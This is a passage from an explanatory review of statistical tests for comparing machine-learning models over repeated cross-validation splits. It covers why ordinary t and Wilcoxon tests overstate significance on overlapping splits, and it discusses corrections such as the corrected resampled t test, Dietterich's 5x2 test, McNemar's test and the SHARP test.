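In the running example this is 7.77 + 7.12 − 9.66 = 5.23, so the standard deviation is 2.29. If the models had faced different random splits, the last term would have been close to zero and the standard deviation about 3.86. It would then take nearly three times as many splits to reduce the noise to the same level. Readers cannot work out the 2.29 from the two separate bars. *LACS* (2026) points out that it is not the difference between the two standard deviations, which here is only 0.12.

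The covariance between the two models' scores is positive because both are tested on the same hard cases. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) relies on the same argument, but its protocol keeps one test set and pairs runs by random seed, so the difficulty of the test set doesn't vary between runs.

Testing both models on the same splits doesn't always make the comparison more precise. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* reports enough to calculate the standard deviation of the paired differences on six datasets. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, it is about 1.5 points, against 2.4 for unpaired scores with the same spread. On the other five, pairing made almost no difference. On Cornell, for example, the paired figure is 9.8 and the unpaired one 9.7. Pairing is still the right default because it takes no extra work, but a researcher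 should check how much it reduced the standard deviation.

If two valid 95% intervals from the same splits don't overlap, the interval for the paired difference will also exclude zero, because the standard deviation of a difference can never be larger than the sum of the two separate standard deviations. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore reasonably treats non-overlapping intervals as a clear separation. When the separate intervals overlap, the interval for the paired difference can still exclude zero. For example, the 95% intervals for A and B overlap, running from 81.9 to 85.9 and from 79.8 to 83.6, but the interval for their paired difference runs from 0.6 to 3.8. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing the interval for the difference whenever the separate ones overlap.

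### Counting wins

Model A won eight of the ten splits. A win count is easy to understand, and one extreme split can change it by only one. But it doesn't measure the size of the wins, and it can look like stronger evidence than it is. Ten tosses of a fair coin give eight or more heads about 5% of the time, and lopsided counts are even more common when the splits share most of their data.

In the graph-data paper's Cornell results, the new method won seven of ten splits, with a mean gain of 2.97 points and a median gain of 4.05. Each test set has only 37 cases, so one case is worth 2.7 points, and the mean and median gains amount to 1.1 and 1.5 cases. The differences on individual splits ranged from −10.81 to +18.92 points, or from four cases fewer to seven more. Even the paper's 95% interval, which treats the splits as independent, runs from −4.05 to +10.00. The win count, mean and median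 can't settle which method is better on Cornell, and the choice between mean and median matters much less than the range.

Counts of splits won and mean differences can also lead to different conclusions. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, one comparison over ten splits has a slightly positive mean difference, although only one split favored the method.

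In a study of product names, Beskorovainyi compares seven models on 30 combinations of product category and split, and classifies each pair by the share of untied combinations won by the model with the higher mean. A share of 90% or more counts as a reliable difference, and 70% to 90% as small but consistent. Below 70%, or with fewer than ten untied combinations, the models count as indistinguishable. Beskorovainyi always reports the mean difference next to the label, which matters because the label reflects only how consistent the direction of the difference is. For example, one model beat another in 17 combinations, tied in 13 and never lost, so the difference counts as reliable, but its average lead was 0.2 points, or less than one test item. The thresholds would need rethinking for ten splits, where a single split moves the share by ten points.

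### Tables that only print the best mean in bold

Many papers report only one mean per method and set the highest in bold. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation, which means outlining structures such as organs or tumors. More than 80% set the best result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test.

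The median improvement in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set in the classification papers had 500 images, so a typical winner was ahead by about five images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. They calculated that a test set would need to be at least eight times larger than the median, or about 4,000 images, to support a gain of 0.01 in accuracy.

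These estimates assume a value for how often both methods are right on the same image, because the papers almost never reported it. Christodoulou and colleagues borrowed typical values from other datasets, and their conclusions held up when they tried higher and lower ones. A list of paired differences contains this information, so the assumption would have been unnecessary if the original papers had published their paired results.

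In the running example, a table of this kind would show **83.9** next to 81.7, but not that A lost two of the ten splits or that its lead ranged from −1.5 to 6.5 points.

### What to report

Zeng and colleagues recommend that any study that compares models by cross-validation state four things:

1. the number of folds;
2. the number of repetitions;
3. the statistical test, including whether it is one-sided or two-sided;
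4. how the results from the folds were combined, including how many values went into the test.

The fourth item, the unit of analysis, is a priority because many papers leave it unclear. A researcher who repeats 5-fold cross-validation 100 times could give the test 100 averages or 500 fold results, and the two are not interchangeable. The running example is also ambiguous, because its 60 training runs could produce ten paired differences, one per split, or thirty, one per repeat. *LACS* avoids this ambiguity by stating that its unit of analysis is the 14 dataset means, not the 42 splits behind them.

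With random splits, the first two items become the number of splits, the share of cases in each test set, and the number of internal repeats. A few more things belong in the report:

- every paired difference, in a small table, a plot or a data file;
- the mean paired difference and the standard deviation of the paired differences, plus the median if it is clearly different;
- wins, losses and ties, next to the mean and never instead of it;
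- what the "±" stands for and, for an interval, how it was computed;
- how many runs failed, and whether the researcher reran them, dropped them or counted them.

For the running example, a short summary of the paired differences could read: "Over ten random 80:20 splits with three training runs each, A was 2.2 points more accurate than B on average (median 2.25, standard deviation across splits 2.3, range −1.5 to 6.5). A was ahead on eight splits and B on two. No runs failed."

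## Why does an ordinary t test across splits find too many differences?

The ordinary paired t test divides the mean paired difference by its textbook standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{K}},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the K paired differences. In the running example, t = 2.2/0.72 = 3.04, which gives the p-value of 0.014.

The formula gives a larger t when K is larger, whether or not the extra values contain new information. The researcher in the example trained each algorithm three times per split, so they could enter 30 differences instead of ten. The difference from a single run has a variance of about 6.75, of which 4.5 comes from the split and 2.25 from the seed. The mean of 30 independent values with that variance would have a standard error of √(6.75/30) = 0.47, so t rises to about 4.6 and the p-value falls below 0.001, even though the data are the same. With 30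 repeats per split instead of three, t would be about 14.7, although the extra runs would barely improve the estimate.

Three runs on one split are not three separate experiments, because they use exactly the same training and test cases. Treating ten splits of one dataset as ten separate experiments is a milder version of the same mistake, because their training and test sets overlap only partly.

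### What two splits have in common

Two random 80:20 splits of the same data share most of their training cases and some of their test cases. In the running example, about 160 of the 200 test cases in each split are training cases in the other. Over ten splits, each algorithm makes 2,000 test predictions, but on only about 890 different cases.

Results from two splits can be correlated even when their training sets share no cases. Dietterich gives the example of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Suppose the data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, and are cut into two halves, with each half used to train a classifier that is tested on the other. If the whole small cluster lands in one half, both results suffer. The classifier trained without the cluster gets every one of its points wrong,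 and the classifier trained with it mislabels some cases from the large cluster. If the small cluster divides evenly, both results improve.

Dietterich also looked for this effect in a real letter-recognition task, using two algorithms he had adjusted to be equally good. The differences from two folds of the same 10-fold cross-validation had a statistically significant correlation, but the differences from two separate datasets did not.

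Correlated results contain less information than independent ones. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, ten 80:20 splits of one dataset give only about as much information as 3.6 separate datasets, each split once. Adding more 80:20 splits cannot raise that number above five.

### Why more splits make it worse

Once the 1,000 cases are fixed, the random splits are independent of each other, so the ordinary t test is roughly valid for the narrow question of whether A and B differ on average over all possible splits of those cases. But as Zeng and colleagues point out, even two models with the same expected performance will almost certainly differ slightly on any finite dataset. With enough splits, the t test will detect that difference, and the researcher will mistake it for a difference between the algorithms.

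In the running example, the covariance between splits was about 1.3, so the particular 1,000 cases the researcher happened to collect would typically give one of two equally good algorithms a lead of about 1.1 points. Even a lead of half a point, which is one extra correct prediction per test set, becomes significant after about 80 splits. About two thirds of datasets would give one algorithm a lead at least that large.

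The size of the error follows from the variance formula for overlapping splits. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two splits. The t test estimates the variance of the mean as (1 − ρ)σ²/K on average, and the true variance is larger by ρσ². So when the algorithms are equally good, t values are spread more widely than the test assumes, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{K\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

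The table applies this to 80:20 splits, with ρ = 0.2 and normally distributed differences. The false positive rate is for a cut-off of 0.05.

| Splits | t values too spread out by a factor of | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 90% |

The rate tends to 100% because the factor grows without limit while the cut-off for t stays close to 2. A different correlation would change how fast the rate rises, but the limit would still be 100% as long as ρ is above zero.

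This also means that a researcher can get almost any p-value by running more splits. If the researcher in the example ran 90 more splits of the same 1,000 cases, and the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, t would rise from 3.04 to 9.6 and the p-value would be far below one in a billion.

### Why the Wilcoxon test does not help

Researchers often switch to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test when they doubt that the differences are normally distributed. This test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. In the running example, the two splits that B won have ranks 1 and 3.5, which sum to 4.5 out of a possible 55. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, a sum at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in about 1.6% of experiments. This p-value of about 0.016 is almost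 the same as the t test's.

The Wilcoxon test doesn't assume normality, but it still assumes that the differences are independent, and differences across splits of the same dataset aren't. If the dataset happens to suit A, positive differences become more likely on every split, so a run of them is much weaker evidence than it would be from ten separate datasets. Ranking the differences doesn't change that. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the Wilcoxon test had about the same false positive rate as the t test, and a paired permutation test, which also doesn't assume normality, had an inflated rate too.

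### Dietterich's simulation

Dietterich (1998) showed the problem in a simulation without training any models. He gave every case in a population a fixed probability that each algorithm would misclassify it. Algorithm A had a low error rate on half of the population and a high one on the other half, and algorithm B had the reverse. Both had the same error rate overall, so any significant difference a test found was a false positive.

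He then drew many random datasets from this population. For each, he repeatedly split the data into two thirds for training and one third for testing, simulated the errors on each test set, and ran a paired t test on the differences.

A random dataset rarely contains exactly equal numbers from the two halves, and the imbalance favors one of the algorithms. Suppose each algorithm has an error rate of 5% on the half where it does well and 15% on the other, and a dataset of 1,000 cases has 530 from the half where A does well. A's expected error rate on this dataset is 9.7% and B's is 10.3%. This gap of 0.6 points is too small to detect on a single test set of 200 cases, because the difference between the algorithms varies by about 3 points from one test set to the next. After 100 splits, the textbook standard error is 0.3 points and t is about 2. After 400 splits, t is about 4. About one dataset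 in sixteen is at least this unbalanced.

In Dietterich's simulation, the t test on repeated random splits had a much higher false positive rate than the four other tests, and the rate rose as he added splits. A t test on a single K-fold cross-validation did not get worse with more folds, since that design tests each case only once. He concluded that the test on repeated splits "should never be used".

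Dietterich deliberately made the simulation a worst case by choosing error rates that maximized the effect of which test cases were randomly drawn. He suspected that real algorithms with similar error rates make most of their mistakes on the same hard cases, near the boundary between classes, so they would rarely be weak on opposite halves of the data. However, the simulation involved no training, so it left out the effect of overlapping training sets.

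He then ran experiments on real data with a decision-tree program and a nearest-neighbor classifier, weakening the better one until the two were equally good. He had already dropped the t test on repeated splits because it performed poorly and took a lot of computation. The t test on 10-fold cross-validation had a false positive rate of up to twice the target.

### False positives with real algorithms

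Zeng and colleagues measured the false positive rate by training models on four datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases, made two copies of it, and shuffled the labels of the same percentage of cases in each copy, choosing the cases separately for each. They ran the same algorithm with the same folds on both copies and tested both sets of models against the original labels. The models differed, but neither copy had an advantage in expected performance, so a valid test would have had a false positive rate of about 5%.

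They repeated this, usually 100 times, for each of the 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, percentage of shuffled labels and tuning method.

| Design | Average false positive rate | Scenarios with a rate clearly above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation, once | about 19% | about 64% |
| 10-fold cross-validation, repeated 30 times | 77% | 100% |

These figures apply to both the t test and the Wilcoxon test. The rate rose with every increase in the number of repetitions and approached 100%.

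The formula above comes close to these results. With 10% test sets and a correlation of 0.1, it gives a false positive rate of 15% for ten results and 74% for 300, if all the results are equally correlated. This agreement is some evidence that the simple model of overlapping splits applies to real algorithms. By the same formula, ten random 80:20 splits would give about 26% false positives, compared with 15% for one run of 10-fold cross-validation.

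Some researchers enter every test prediction into the test separately, so 10-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases gives 1,000 values instead of ten. On the metabolic data, this raised the false positive rate from 24% to 38% for a single cross-validation, and from 81% to 84% for 30 repetitions. Predictions within a fold come from the same fitted model, so they may be even more strongly correlated than the averages of different folds.

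### Choosing a setup that gives significance

If the p-value depends on the number of folds and repetitions, a researcher can change the conclusion by changing those numbers. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues measured this effect on three sets of brain scans, used to recognize Alzheimer's disease, autism and, in a large study of children called ABCD, a child's sex.

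In each training run, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They then made two models from it by adding a random vector to its coefficients for one and subtracting the same vector for the other. They repeated the comparison 100 times for each setup and counted how often a paired t test gave p < 0.05.

On the ABCD data, going from one repetition of cross-validation to ten raised this share by 49 percentage points on average. Going from two folds to 50 added another 7 points on average. The patterns were similar with small neural networks, and with permutation tests in place of t tests. In simulated data, the number of repetitions had less effect with 100,000 cases than with 10,000.

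These shares include some correct detections as well as false positives. Neither model has an advantage before the random vector is known, but a particular vector can make one of them truly better on new cases, and a test that detects this difference is correct. The steep rise with more repetitions is harder to justify, because repeating cross-validation adds no cases and improves precision only slightly.

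Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, using 25 combinations of folds and repetitions and four significance tests, which gave 100 possible analyses for each pair of classifiers. On the ABCD data, almost every pair differed significantly in at least one analysis, but no pair did in all 100. Three pairs came close to a consistent result, with significant differences in more than 80% of the combinations under each test. All three included the nearest-neighbor classifier, which was 7 to 13 points less accurate than the others. On the Alzheimer's data, the average accuracies of all five classifiers were between 78% and 80%, and some analyses still produced significant differences.

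A researcher could try different cross-validation setups until the new model comes out better, then report only that setup. Reviewers would have little reason to object, because there is no standard setup. When Jafrasteh and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for cross-validation, they found studies with every number of folds from two to ten, and many with more than 20.

Random splits make this even easier, because the researcher can add them one at a time and check the p-value after each. Fixing the number of splits in advance prevents this, but with ten splits the false positive rate is still about 26% under the assumptions in the first table.

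### How common the mistake is

Researchers have warned about this problem for a long time. A year after Dietterich's paper, Nadeau and Bengio wrote that most tests used in machine learning ignored the variability from the choice of training set. Zeng and colleagues checked whether biomedical researchers now take the dependence into account. They searched for studies published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of at least 15.

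Of the 1,875 studies in the survey that compared model performance, only 210 described a test on cross-validation results clearly enough to judge. Of those, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent results, most often the paired t test or the Wilcoxon. The survey included studies with repeated random splits as well as K-fold cross-validation.

The share did not change detectably over the five years, and it was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code. Neuroscience had the lowest share of any field with at least ten studies, at 84%. Zeng and colleagues had made the same mistake in their own earlier work. They attribute it to a gap in statistical training rather than carelessness, since sharing code and filling in checklists do not reveal a wrong assumption that few reviewers look for.

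The survey covers only leading biomedical journals, and the 210 studies are a small part of those that compared models. It doesn't show how often the mistake occurs in the studies with vague descriptions, although there is no obvious reason why it would be less common there.

### An invalid test does not make a finding false

Zeng and colleagues do not claim that 97% of the studies reported false positives. Overlapping splits distort the estimated uncertainty, which affects p-values and confidence intervals, but they do not bias the average difference, so the 2.2 points in the running example are still a fair estimate of A's lead.

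Whether a finding remains significant after allowing for the overlap depends mostly on how large the difference was compared with the noise. With ten splits, a t value of 15 would remain significant after any reasonable allowance, but a t value of 3 might not. The total number of false findings also depends on how often researchers compare algorithms that are about equally good, which the survey did not measure.

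When results from different splits are positively correlated, the ordinary t test underestimates the standard error, so it errs mainly toward finding too many differences. If it still finds no significant difference, a test that enlarges the standard error to account for the overlap won't find one either.

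## Which tests allow for overlapping splits, and how well do they work?

The standard error in a test on repeated splits has to account for the correlation between results from different splits. Some tests assume a value for this correlation. Others require dividing the data differently, so that the researcher can avoid the correlation or measure it.

### The corrected resampled t test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that needs no extra training runs. It starts from the variance formula for overlapping splits, with σ² as the variance of one paired difference and ρ as the correlation between two of them. The sample variance s² of the differences equals σ²(1 − ρ) on average, so the formula becomes

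$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\mathbb{E}[s^2]\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right).$$

The ordinary t test uses only the 1/K and leaves out the other term. To fill it in, Nadeau and Bengio rely on the approximation described earlier: if a model's loss on a test case doesn't depend on which cases it trained on, ρ equals the test fraction. The missing term ρ/(1 − ρ) is then the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. This gives the corrected resampled t test:

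$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{K}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}}$$

The researcher compares t with a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which determines how large t must be to count as significant. For 80:20 splits, the added test-to-training ratio is 200/800, or 0.25.

In the running example, s² is 5.23 and K is 10, so the standard error is √(0.35 × 5.23) = 1.35 points, nearly twice the 0.72 used in the ordinary test. This gives t = 1.63 and a p-value of about 0.14, where the ordinary test gave 0.014. The cut-off for nine degrees of freedom is 2.26, so the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 5.3 points. A's average lead is 2.2 points, but the data are also compatible with B being slightly better or A being 5 points ahead.

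The added ratio is 0.11 for 90:10 splits and 1 for 50:50 splits. But 90:10 splits have smaller test sets, which make the differences noisier and increase s², so the lower ratio doesn't make them more precise.

### If the assumed correlation is wrong

The corrected test still finds too many differences if the true correlation is above the test fraction, and misses some it could have found if the correlation is below it. With ten 80:20 splits and normally distributed differences, the false positive rate would be about 2% at a true correlation of 0.1, 10% at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4.

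A researcher can also calculate how low the correlation would have to be for the result to become significant. In the running example, the threshold is about 0.075. The overlap between test sets alone suggests a correlation of 0.2, so to claim significance the researcher would need a good argument that the splits are so close to independent.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on a letter-recognition task with 20,000 cases. They drew 500 samples of 300 letters and, using a cut-off of 0.10, compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbor classifier that they had weakened to the same level. The ordinary t test on repeated splits rejected far too often. The corrected test, with 90:10 splits, had a false positive rate that was usually right or slightly too low. Using more than 15 splits added little to its power.

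### What more splits add

The table shows how the results of the running example would change with the number of splits if the mean and standard deviation of the differences stayed the same. The last column is the power of the test if A's true lead is 2.2 points and the assumed correlation is right.

| Splits | Standard error | Smallest significant lead | p-value for a lead of 2.2 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
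| 5 | 1.53 | 4.3 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 30% |
| 20 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 46% |
| Unlimited | 1.14 | 2.2 | 0.054 | 49% |

The first few extra splits help, partly because they raise the degrees of freedom and so lower the cut-off for t. After about 20, more splits add little. Even with unlimited splits, a true lead of 2.2 points would be significant only about half the time, because 1,000 cases are too few to measure it well.

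Collecting more data helps much more. If the noise falls in proportion to the size of the dataset, ten splits would reach 80% power with about 3,800 cases, and a very large number of splits would reach it with about 2,100.

### Internal repeats and rounds of K-fold

The correction applies to splits, so the researcher should first average the internal repeats within each split and set K to the number of splits, which is ten in the running example. Entering all thirty individual results would leave the standard error almost unchanged at 1.35, but the test would use 29 degrees of freedom instead of nine, and the p-value would fall from 0.14 to 0.11.

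The error is much larger when there are few splits and many repeats. Suppose the researcher had trained each algorithm ten times on each of three splits, with the same split variance (4.5) and seed variance (2.25) as before. Treating the data correctly as three values would give a 95% interval of about ±7.1 points, while treating them as thirty would give ±2.5 points. Three splits provide very little information about how much results vary between splits, and more seeds don't change that.

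The same formula works for K-fold cross-validation. The correctipy software package for these tests, described in *Test statistic mathematics*, sets the correlation for a single K-fold run to 1/K, which is again the test fraction. With five folds, the added ratio is 0.25, as for 80:20 splits. The package also has a version for repeated K-fold cross-validation, which Bouckaert and Frank set out in 2004. This version counts every fold of every round as one value, so 5-fold cross-validation repeated ten times gives 50 values.

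Unlike averaging internal repeats, averaging the folds in each round and entering one value per round invalidates the corrected t test. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, every round would give the same average, because every round tests all the cases once. The correlation between rounds would therefore be 1, not 0.2. In practice, the rounds differ slightly, and the test underestimates the uncertainty of the result because it relies on this small spread. Zeng and colleagues found that the test has a high false positive rate when used this way.

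Averaging repeats within a split causes no such problem, because each value still comes from a single test set of 200 cases.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Estimating the correlation from the data would be better than assuming it, but this isn't possible with ordinary random splits or folds. Zeng and colleagues explain that the differences provide only two statistics, their mean and sample variance, to estimate three unknowns: the true mean, the true variance and the correlation.

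For example, we would expect a sample variance of about 5.23 if σ² were 6.5 and the correlation 0.2, but also if σ² were 10.5 and the correlation 0.5. The standard error of the mean is 1.35 points in the first case and 2.40 in the second, and we can't tell from the ten differences which case holds. Running more splits doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of σ²(1 − ρ) more exact.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of the result from a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. Zeng and colleagues note that this proof extends to repeated K-fold cross-validation, which has the same pattern of correlations. For random splits, Eve and colleagues cite a similar proof by Nadeau and Bengio, which covers every estimator that adds up the individual test losses, their squares and their products.

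A valid test therefore needs either an assumption about the correlation or a design in which some of the results are independent.

### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich proposed a test in 1998 that avoids most of the overlap by cutting the data in half:

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. Train both algorithms on one half and test them on the other, then swap the halves. This gives two paired differences, d₁ and d₂.
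3. Estimate the variance for this round as s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2.
4. Repeat with new random halves until there are five rounds.
5. Divide the very first difference by the square root of the average of the five variances, and compare the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

$$t=\frac{d_{1}^{(1)}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}s_r^2}}$$

Within a round, the two training sets don't overlap and neither do the two test sets, so the gap between d₁ and d₂ is a fairly reliable measure of the noise. The test takes only ten training runs per algorithm.

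A weakness of the 5×2 cross-validation t test is that its numerator uses only one of the ten differences. The same ten runs could therefore give ten different t values, depending on which difference is used. In the running example, if the noise shrinks in proportion to the size of the test set, a single difference on 500 test cases would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The cut-off for five degrees of freedom is 2.57, so A would need to lead by about 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the corrected t test on ten splits. The models would also have trained on 500 cases instead of 800.

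Alpaydin proposed a variant in 1999 that uses all ten differences. It adds up their squares, divides by twice the sum of the five variances, and compares the result with an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. Zeng and colleagues found that the variant has higher power than the original and keeps false positives under control.

In Dietterich's experiments, the 5×2 test had an acceptable false positive rate. The t test on 10-fold cross-validation had more power but too many false positives. Nadeau and Bengio later found that the corrected t test had more power than the 5×2 test, even though it used only 60% of the data. They restricted it so that every test would compare models trained on 150 of their 300 letters.

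### McNemar's test on a single split

If training is so expensive that each algorithm can run only once, there is just one paired difference and no spread to measure. McNemar's test uses the individual test cases instead. It looks only at the cases on which the two fitted models disagree, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't favor either. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good, b and c should be about the same. The test statistic is

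$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

Suppose A and B disagree on 31 of the 200 test cases. On split 6 of the running example, A leads by 6.5 points, or 13 cases, so b = 22 and c = 9. The statistic is 4.6 and the p-value is 0.03. On split 1, A leads by five cases, so b = 18 and c = 13. The statistic is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.47. McNemar's test would give a significant difference only on split 6 of the ten splits.

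Dietterich notes that the test doesn't measure how results vary with the training set or the random seed, so it suits comparisons of algorithms only when that variation is small. He also notes that it compares the algorithms at the size of the training set, which must be well below the size of the full dataset to leave enough cases for testing.

The p-value from McNemar's test is valid for the two fitted models, because the test cases are independent once training has finished. Tests of this kind can mislead when researchers use them to compare algorithms. Reimers and Gurevych found that two runs of the same network often differed significantly. Dietterich still recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that can run only once, since it was the only such test he tried with an acceptable false positive rate. For algorithms that can run ten times, he preferred the 5×2 test, which had slightly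 more power and measures the effect of the training set directly. Zeng and colleagues advise against a single split on small datasets.

### Would new splits give the same verdict?

Two researchers can apply the same test to the same dataset and reach different conclusions because they drew different random splits. Bouckaert and Frank (2004) studied how often a test gives the same result when only the random splits change, which they called replicability, and how this depends on the number of repetitions. Researchers cite their paper, among others, when they recommend repeating cross-validation many times.

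In the running example, the textbook standard error of 0.72 points understates the uncertainty about A's lead in general, but it does describe how much the mean would vary if the researcher drew ten new splits of the same 1,000 cases. If A's average lead over all possible splits of this dataset is 2.2 points, the corrected t test would be significant in about 22% of such redraws. Two researchers who each drew their own ten splits would then reach different verdicts about a third of the time.

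With 100 splits, the mean would vary by only about 0.23 points between redraws. This usually makes the verdict more stable, except when the result is close to the cut-off. In the running example, the p-value approaches 0.054 as the number of splits grows. About 35% of redraws with 100 splits would be significant, so the verdict would be no more stable than with ten. Reporting an interval works better here, because the interval would be almost the same in every redraw, while the verdict would change.

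A replicable result can also be wrong. With enough splits of one dataset, the ordinary t test almost always finds a significant difference, even between equally good algorithms.

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) provides a measure of replicability for p-values. The measure shows whether a given large number of repetitions is enough for another researcher with the same data and different splits to reach the same conclusion.

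Fava also proves that averages over many splits are approximately normal in large samples, under weak conditions that cover methods such as random forests and neural networks. This makes it possible to build confidence intervals without assuming a particular correlation. However, the usual normal interval can be too narrow for comparing two models, so Fava develops a separate method for that case which accounts for the dependence between splits. These intervals describe the models trained on this particular dataset. In one of Fava's examples, a government wants to know how well the model it has just trained predicts poverty. The corrected t test is meant to support a broader claim about how the algorithms would perform if trained on a new dataset.

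### Independent halves and the SHARP test

Nadeau and Bengio suggested a second method, which does not assume a correlation. The researcher splits the dataset into two halves and runs the whole comparison in each. The two results are independent because the halves share no cases, so half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset half the size of the original. Averaging the estimates from five to ten different pairs of halves gives a steadier estimate.

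A result from half the data should be noisier than one from all of it, so this variance estimate is probably too high for the full dataset. Nadeau and Bengio therefore called the method the conservative Z test. In their simulations, it had about the same power as the corrected t test but took several times more computation.

The SHARP test (short for Split-HAlf RePeated), which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2026, also uses independent halves, but estimates the correlation as well as the variance:

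1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation within each half and average the paired differences. This gives one result per half.
3. Repeat with new random halves, 30 or 60 times in the published tests.
4. Estimate the mean, the variance σ² and the correlation ρ from all the pairs of results.
5. Divide the overall mean by its estimated standard error and compare it with a normal distribution.

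The estimate in step 4 is possible because there are two kinds of pairs. Two results from the same round are independent, so half their squared gap is σ² on average. Two results from different rounds share some cases, so half their squared gap is only σ²(1 − ρ). If the first average is 6.0 and the second is 4.5, then σ² is 6.0 and ρ is 0.25. With J rounds, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

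This is how SHARP gets around having three unknowns but only two pieces of information. Zeng and colleagues tried several standard ways of turning the estimates into a p-value. They chose a score test, which estimates σ² and ρ as if the true difference were zero, because it controlled false positives best.

SHARP trains the models on half as much data as ordinary cross-validation. On a dataset of 1,000 cases, each half has 500, so with five folds the models train on 400 cases instead of 800. If A is better with 400 training cases and B with 800, SHARP will favor the wrong algorithm for anyone who plans to train on the full dataset. Eve and colleagues found on real data that rankings can depend on the training size. Small datasets can also have too few cases in some classes. Zeng and colleagues could not use samples of 100 handwritten digits, because a test fold within a half might not contain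 all ten digits.

SHARP also takes a lot of computation. Sixty rounds with two halves and five folds require 600 training runs per algorithm, compared with 30 in the running example, although each run uses less data.

### How the tests compare

Zeng and colleagues compared SHARP with 12 other tests on the 420 simulated scenarios they had used to measure the false positives of the ordinary t test. To measure power, they trained the same algorithm on a clean copy of the data and on a copy with some of the labels shuffled. The clean copy should give better models, so they counted a test as successful only if it found a difference in favor of the clean copy.

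For interval coverage, they counted how often each test's 95% interval contained the true difference, which they estimated by averaging over many separate samples.

| Test | Training runs per algorithm | False positives | Average power | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP, 5 folds | 600 | Under control in nearly all scenarios | Highest | 96% |
| Corrected t test, 5 folds | 300 | Clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios | Slightly below SHARP | 95% on average, but uneven |
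| 5×2 t test | 10 | Under control | 27.8 points below SHARP | Close to 100% |
| Empirical test of differences | 300 | Under control | Lowest | Close to 100% |

The empirical test of differences in the last row computes its p-value by doubling the share of splits on which the overall winner lost. In the running example, A lost two of ten splits, so the p-value is 0.4. A result can be significant at the 0.05 level only if the winner loses fewer than about one split in forty, which explains the test's low power.

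Coverage close to 100% means the intervals are wider than they need to be, which goes together with the low power of the same two tests.

Some bootstrap methods also controlled false positives. Zeng and colleagues trained on a bootstrap sample, tested on the cases left out, and took the interval from the spread of 300 such results. This was valid but had much less power than SHARP. Running an ordinary t test on resampled split results was not valid, because it treats them as independent.

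#### Where the corrected t test failed

The corrected t test had a false positive rate clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with 5-fold cross-validation and in 44% with 10-fold. A perfectly calibrated test would have a rate that high by chance in no more than about 3% of scenarios. With five folds, the corrected t test's intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time on average, but this varied widely between scenarios. Zeng and colleagues attribute the variation to the test's fixed correlation, which cannot adapt to the data.

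In these simulations, the shuffled labels stay the same in every split of a dataset. If one copy gets less harmful errors by chance, its models will have a small advantage on every split. The correction allows for shared test cases but not for a chance advantage shared across training sets, so this probably explains part of the excess. It would also explain why ten folds did worse than five. With ten folds, any two training sets in a round share 89% of their cases, compared with 75% for five, while the assumed correlation drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

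When Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of simulating data, the corrected t test controlled false positives, had stable coverage and was about as powerful as SHARP with five folds. Their other conclusions stayed the same. Nadeau and Bengio had also found the corrected test well calibrated with 10% test sets, in an experiment with only two algorithms and one dataset. How well the test works therefore depends on the problem, and researchers usually can't tell in advance how well it will work on theirs.

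The benchmark comes from SHARP's inventors, and it compares models trained by one algorithm on differently corrupted data. Because it doesn't compare different algorithms, it doesn't test SHARP's main weakness, that two algorithms may rank differently when they train on half the data.

#### Which test to use

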